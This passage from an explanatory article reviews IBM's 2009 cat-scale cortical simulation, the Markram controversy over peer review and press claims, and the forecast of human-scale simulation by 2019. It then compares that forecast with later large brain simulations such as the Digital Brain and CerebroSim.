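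Izhikevich's method nonetheless used little processor time for the number of synapses it simulated. His run took 1,350 processor-days, while IBM's faster run took about 140 per second of model time at 1 hertz, so he used about ten times the processor time for over a hundred times the synapses. His processors were faster, he had no learning rule to compute, and the firing rates may have differed, so the figures do not show which program was more efficient. They do show how much the processor time needed for a "brain-sized" network depends on what the program has to compute for each synapse.

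The 2005 run also contradicts some of the praise for C2. IBM's internal award citation, which Modha reprints, says the cat-scale work was more than ten times larger than any previously reported cortical simulation. That is true only if one excludes networks like Izhikevich's, whose synapses are not stored and cannot learn. The press release made the safer claim that C2 was the first "near real-time" simulation at that scale.

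### Peer review and the prize

Markram's account of the prize has the timing wrong. IBM announced the result at the SC09 conference, which required abstracts for Gordon Bell entries by 3 April 2009 and full papers by 13 April, seven months before the press release. Berkeley Lab had already listed the paper as a finalist in its preview of the conference. However, IBM dates the Dawn result to May 2009, so the group probably updated its entry after the deadline.

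The question of peer review is less clear-cut. SC09's *Papers* (2009) reports that each of the 261 submissions to the regular programme received at least four reviews, and that over 100 committee members met for two days to choose 59. The cat-scale paper was not one of these. dblp's *SC 2009* (2009), an index of the proceedings, lists it among nine Gordon Bell finalists, separately from the technical papers. A paper could go through both processes. One on Anton, a supercomputer for simulating molecules, appears in both lists and won the conference's best-paper award.

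Markram's statement that IBM's paper had no peer review is too strong. A committee selected the finalists. According to SC15, the same conference six years later, its committee consisted of past winners and other leaders in high-performance computing, and scientific results alone were not enough to win the prize. If the 2009 committee was similar, computing experts judged the paper. There is no sign that neuroscientists reviewed its biological claims, so Markram was probably right that his own field had not checked it.

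This matters less for the prize than Markram supposed. ACM (2009) honoured the team for C2's innovations in "computation, memory, and communication" and for two simulations of unprecedented scale, neither of which depended on resemblance to a cat's brain.

### What IBM told the public

The charge of deception has more substance, though the evidence varies by document. The paper's subtitle refers only to "cortical simulations" with 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses. In its press release, IBM (2009) claimed a "cortical simulation of the brain that exceeds the scale of a cat cortex". Berkeley Lab changed this to a simulation "of a brain", under a headline about the "First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex". Each phrase is defensible if the reader notices that "scale" and "size" refer to the number of parts.

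Many journalists dropped the qualification. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) said the computer was tracing how a cat's "thoughts are formed", though it also noted that the computer did not act like a cat. Discover's *IBM's Billion-Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* credited the result to BlueMatter, which had no part in it. Two years later, Fischetti's headline still described IBM as simulating "All of the Cat Brain". Journalists had treated the mouse-scale work the same way in 2007, for instance in Neowin's *mouse brain simulated on computer*.

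Modha tried to correct this. According to IEEE Spectrum, he insisted to every journalist who interviewed him that it was "A cat-SCALE simulation". After the rat-scale run, he had answered the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" with "No". He called any simulation "a kind of 'cartoon'" and wrote that biophysical realism was not the aim. These statements make it hard to believe that he meant to pass the network off as an animal's brain.

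But the disclaimers were on his blog and in his interviews, and IBM's press release included none of them. The release did not mention that the neurons were simplified, and referred to "sophisticated biological details from neurophysiology and neuroanatomy". It twice called the simulation "near real-time". On the same day, Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, gave the speed as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. A reporter who had only the release could easily have formed the impression that Markram complained about. The release was misleading, but "hoax" is the wrong word for a simulation that IBM ran and described accurately in its technical paper.

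### The same questions for Blue Brain

Seung thought that Markram had cast doubt on his own project by accusing a competitor of fakery. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain, so Seung asked how anyone could know that Markram was not "a scammer too". Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion for success. Researchers could eventually compare a simulated animal's behavior with the real animal's, but that test is useful only near the end of the work. Until then they need another way to measure progress, and neither project had one. Scientific American points out that both groups' networks had no senses and no means of movement, and that their activity looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like anything a cat does.

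Blue Brain also lacked a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Markram's group placed its detailed neurons together and let a synapse form, with some probability, wherever an axon happened to touch a dendrite. Neuroscientists call this Peters' rule and had already found violations of it. IBM's networks lacked a connectome too, since their wiring was random in 2007 and at best statistically matched to a cat's in 2009.

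Seung did not think a connectome would be enough either. Researchers already had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but when he wrote, nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. They lacked good models of the worm's neurons, and the map did not show which synapses were excitatory and which inhibitory.

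## The forecast of a human-scale simulation by 2019

The day after IBM announced the rat-scale run, Modha estimated what a human-scale one would require. He put the human cortex at about 22 billion neurons, 400 times as many as the rat-scale network, and scaled up the machine's speed and memory by the same factor. The Blue Gene/L's 92 teraflop/s became 36.8 petaflop/s, and its 8 terabytes of memory became 3.2 petabytes. Modha called this a "naïve extrapolation" and a minimum. It assumed the same simple neurons and synapses, and he warned that more complex ones would need even more resources and that power and floor space would become major obstacles.

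A machine of that size would only have matched the rat-scale run's speed, which was nine times slower than real time at a firing rate of 1 hertz. Running in real time would have required 331 petaflop/s. Modha also estimated that the simulation would need about 2 petabytes per second of communication bandwidth, which looks like a mistake, because the inputs he lists (22 billion neurons, 8,000 synapses each, one spike per second and 66 bytes per message) multiply to 11.6 petabytes per second.

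The better-known forecast came with the cat-scale announcement. Modha predicted that in 2019, on a supercomputer with 1 exaflop/s and 4 petabytes of memory, a near real-time human-scale simulation "may become possible". He started from the faster of the two runs on Dawn, a 0.5 petaflop/s machine, which had simulated a network 4.5% the scale of the human cortex at 1/83 of real time. Dividing 0.5 by 0.045 and multiplying by 83 gives 922 petaflop/s, a little under 1 exaflop/s. Dividing Dawn's 144 terabytes of memory by 0.045 gives 3.2 petabytes, less than the 4 petabytes in the forecast. Modha arrived at the year by extending the trend lines on a chart of supercomputer speeds since the early 1990s by ten years.

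IBM's requirement had risen 27-fold in two years. A factor of nine comes from aiming for real time instead of the rat-scale run's pace. Most of the remaining factor of three comes from the 2009 version of C2, which needed more machine time per synapse. In 2011 the IBM group sounded even more confident, writing that human-scale simulations appeared inevitable within a decade, though it added that nobody had yet discovered the brain's core algorithms.

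In a 2009 lecture, according to Scientific American, Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. This was bolder than IBM's forecast of a network with a certain number of parts. His deadline passed without a simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best-known model, published in 2015, had about 31,000 neurons of rat cortex. The much larger Human Brain Project, which Markram initiated and the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, did not produce a simulated human brain either. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes human brain modelling as dominated by feasibility studies, which test whether a supercomputer can handle a network of that size and do not try to reproduce particular circuits or behaviours faithfully.

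### Scaling up IBM's own runs

The 1 exaflop/s in the forecast depends heavily on which run one starts from. The calculation below is not IBM's. It scales each of the three main runs to 200 trillion synapses, IBM's 2009 figure for the human cortex, in real time at a firing rate of 1 hertz:

required speed = peak speed of the machine × slowdown per hertz × (200 trillion ÷ synapses in the run)

| Run | Peak speed | Slowdown per hertz | Synapses | Speed required at human scale |
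|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat-scale, 2007 | 92 teraflop/s | 9 | 448 billion | 0.37 exaflop/s |
| Faster Dawn run, 2009 | 0.5 petaflop/s | 83 | 9 trillion | 0.92 exaflop/s |
| More detailed Dawn run, 2009 | 0.5 petaflop/s | 643 | 8.87 trillion | 7.2 exaflop/s |

The highest estimate is twenty times the lowest, although all three runs used C2, point neurons and a Blue Gene machine. Differences in the synapse model, the time step and the program's efficiency explain most of the gap.

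The estimate also depends on whether a run is scaled by synapses or by neurons. The more detailed Dawn run had fewer synapses per neuron, so at 200 trillion synapses it would have about 36 billion neurons, compared with the 20 billion IBM assumed for a human cortex. Scaling it to 20 billion neurons instead gives 4.0 exaflop/s. A higher firing rate would raise every figure, and Golosio and colleagues say that cortical neurons fire up to around ten times per second. Modha's 1 exaflop/s was therefore a reasonable reading of one run, but IBM's own data could have supported a figure several times higher. None of these estimates includes the computation needed to give the neurons branches.

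### The runs that followed

The hardware arrived about three years later than forecast. In 2019 the fastest computer on the TOP500 list, Summit, had a peak speed of 0.2 exaflop/s. In May 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the list to pass 1 exaflop/s.

IBM reached a human-like number of synapses well before 2019, but with a different kind of network. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports a simulation of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, the Livermore machine that followed Dawn. The synapse count falls between the two estimates the paper cites for the human brain, 60 trillion and 240 trillion, but the neuron count is about six times the brain's. The simulation used Compass, the TrueNorth simulator, so each neuron had only 256 synapses. Macaque wiring data guided the connections between regions. IBM wrote that it had "not built a biologically realistic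 simulation of the complete human brain".

The Sequoia run was 1,542 times slower than real time, so it took about 13 minutes to simulate half a second. Sequoia's peak speed was about 20 petaflop/s, so by the arithmetic above, real time would have required about 31 exaflop/s. The report on the run does not give a firing rate, which rules out a direct comparison with the C2 figures. Modha (2012), in a blog post also titled *10¹⁴*, describes a smaller Compass run earlier that year in which the neurons fired at an average of 8.1 hertz. If Sequoia's neurons fired at a similar rate, real time would have required nearly 4 exaflop/s per hertz.

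Modha later estimated in *TrueNorth's neurons to revolutionize system architecture* that a computer running the Sequoia simulation in real time would draw 12 gigawatts, while a human brain uses 20 watts. Sequoia drew about 8 megawatts, so he seems to have multiplied its power by the simulation's slowdown. The estimate assumes no improvement in efficiency, and he used it to argue for the chip he was announcing. Still, the 2009 forecast specified speed and memory but not power, which turned out to seriously limit how fast supercomputers could grow.

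*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, a model of the whole human brain with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). One second of model time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired at about 7 hertz, 78.8 seconds at 15 hertz and 118.8 seconds at 30 hertz. Dividing 65 by 7 gives a slowdown per hertz of about 9, the same as in IBM's rat-scale run, but this comparison is too favorable to the Digital Brain because its running time falls only slightly when the neurons fire less often. At 1 hertz, it would probably still be more than 50 times slower than real time.

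The neuron count is also less impressive than it looks. About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, where Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 100 synapses. They gave cortical neurons an average of 1,000, although they acknowledge that the real number can be as high as 10,000. Their regional averages add up to about 24 trillion synapses, half the headline figure, perhaps because the headline figure counts each connection twice, once for each of the two types of receptor it acts through. The model has no axonal delays, and its synapses do not learn. According to Golosio and colleagues, it does not store information about individual synapses. This is consistent with the hardware's total memory, which works out at under 5 bytes per synapse, compared with about 16 in C2.

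Unlike IBM, Lu and colleagues fitted their model to measurements from the brain of one of the paper's authors. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect measure of the activity of many thousands of neurons at once. After tuning, the correlation between the model's signals and the author's was 0.93 at rest. During a picture-rating task, it averaged only 0.53 across the brain. It was 0.98 in the visual region, but the average is more informative because the researchers had fed that region a signal estimated from the same scan.

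*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes the most recent attempt, a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. LineShine took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s (Xinhua, *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture*, 2026). The simulation used nodes with a combined peak of about 2.2 exaflop/s and over 10 petabytes of memory, more than twice what Modha had specified in 2009. LineShine also serves artificial intelligence, and Xinhua notes that the field uses such machines to train and run models. The capable AI systems of 2026 came from trained networks of that kind, not from simulated cortex.

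CerebroSim's main phase took about 2,900 seconds of computation, but Feng and colleagues do not state how much model time that covered, so it is unclear how close the simulation came to real time. Its "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which have one equation for the voltage and a threshold for firing, are simpler than Izhikevich's. The synapses have delays but fixed strengths. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they think there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

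Fixed synapses also save memory, because CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron fires, much as Izhikevich's program did in 2005. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Feng and colleagues do not say whether the full run regenerated its synapses or stored them.

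Feng and colleagues do little to check the simulation against biology. They plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons from one sensory area for a healthy brain and for a brain with epilepsy, and describe the healthy pattern as more stable. They do not compare either plot with recordings, and they acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals.

None of these runs achieved what the 2009 forecast implied, a C2-style network running at close to real time with a separate, changeable strength for each of 200 trillion synapses. Memory may no longer be the obstacle. Golosio and colleagues estimate that their software could fit 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European exascale machine. That would equal the number of neurons in the human cortex and half of IBM's figure for its synapses, but they have not measured how fast the simulation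 would run.

### Peak speed and the cost of detail

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1% of the peak speed of its nodes. As with C2, moving data probably took most of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit mammal-sized simulations more than processing power does.

Adding processors can make a simulation slower. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on chips that keep memory beside each processor core. On four chips, the model ran 22.7 times faster than real time. On eight chips, with twice the peak speed, it ran at most 15.6 times faster than real time. IBM forecast that a human-scale simulation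 would run in real time, so simulating a day of brain activity would take a day. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that real time is too slow for much research on learning, which can require simulating hours or days of activity.

Adding branches to the neurons increases the computation needed far more than anything in IBM's runs. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku spread its 9 million neurons over 145,728 nodes, or about 62 per node. Fugaku's peak speed is about half an exaflop/s. Scaling the run to 20 billion neurons at the same pace would take roughly 1,100 exaflop/s, about 150 times the highest of the three estimates from IBM's runs. This estimate is rough because the Fugaku run also used a small fraction of the machine's peak, and better software might reduce the total considerably.

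Published estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain vary even more widely. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for copying a brain in software, estimates that a human-sized network of spiking neurons needs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the same as IBM's 1 exaflop/s. Its estimate rises to 10²² for a model that also follows ion channels and currents throughout each cell, and to 10⁴³ for one that tracks individual molecules. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, regardless of how the program worked. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed. If his lower figure is right, Dawn already had half the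 necessary speed in 2009, but the software was missing.

A large run can narrow part of this range by measuring the time, memory and power that one model takes on one machine. A forecaster can scale those figures with some confidence if the model stays the same. But a run cannot show that the model contains the detail a brain needs to work. For example, Lu and colleagues tuned the Digital Brain on a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that much larger networks produced highly consistent fMRI signals. Agreement with the scans therefore gives no reason to think that 86 billion neurons are necessary, or that point neurons are good enough.

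Zanichelli and colleagues call how much biological detail a simulation needs a "central, unresolved question". Citing Carlsmith, they say that two to five compartments per neuron may be enough for many purposes, but that proteins, glia and chemical signals that spread outside synapses could also matter. They propose to settle the question in roundworms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could map the wiring and record the activity of the same animal, then test models against both. They expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.
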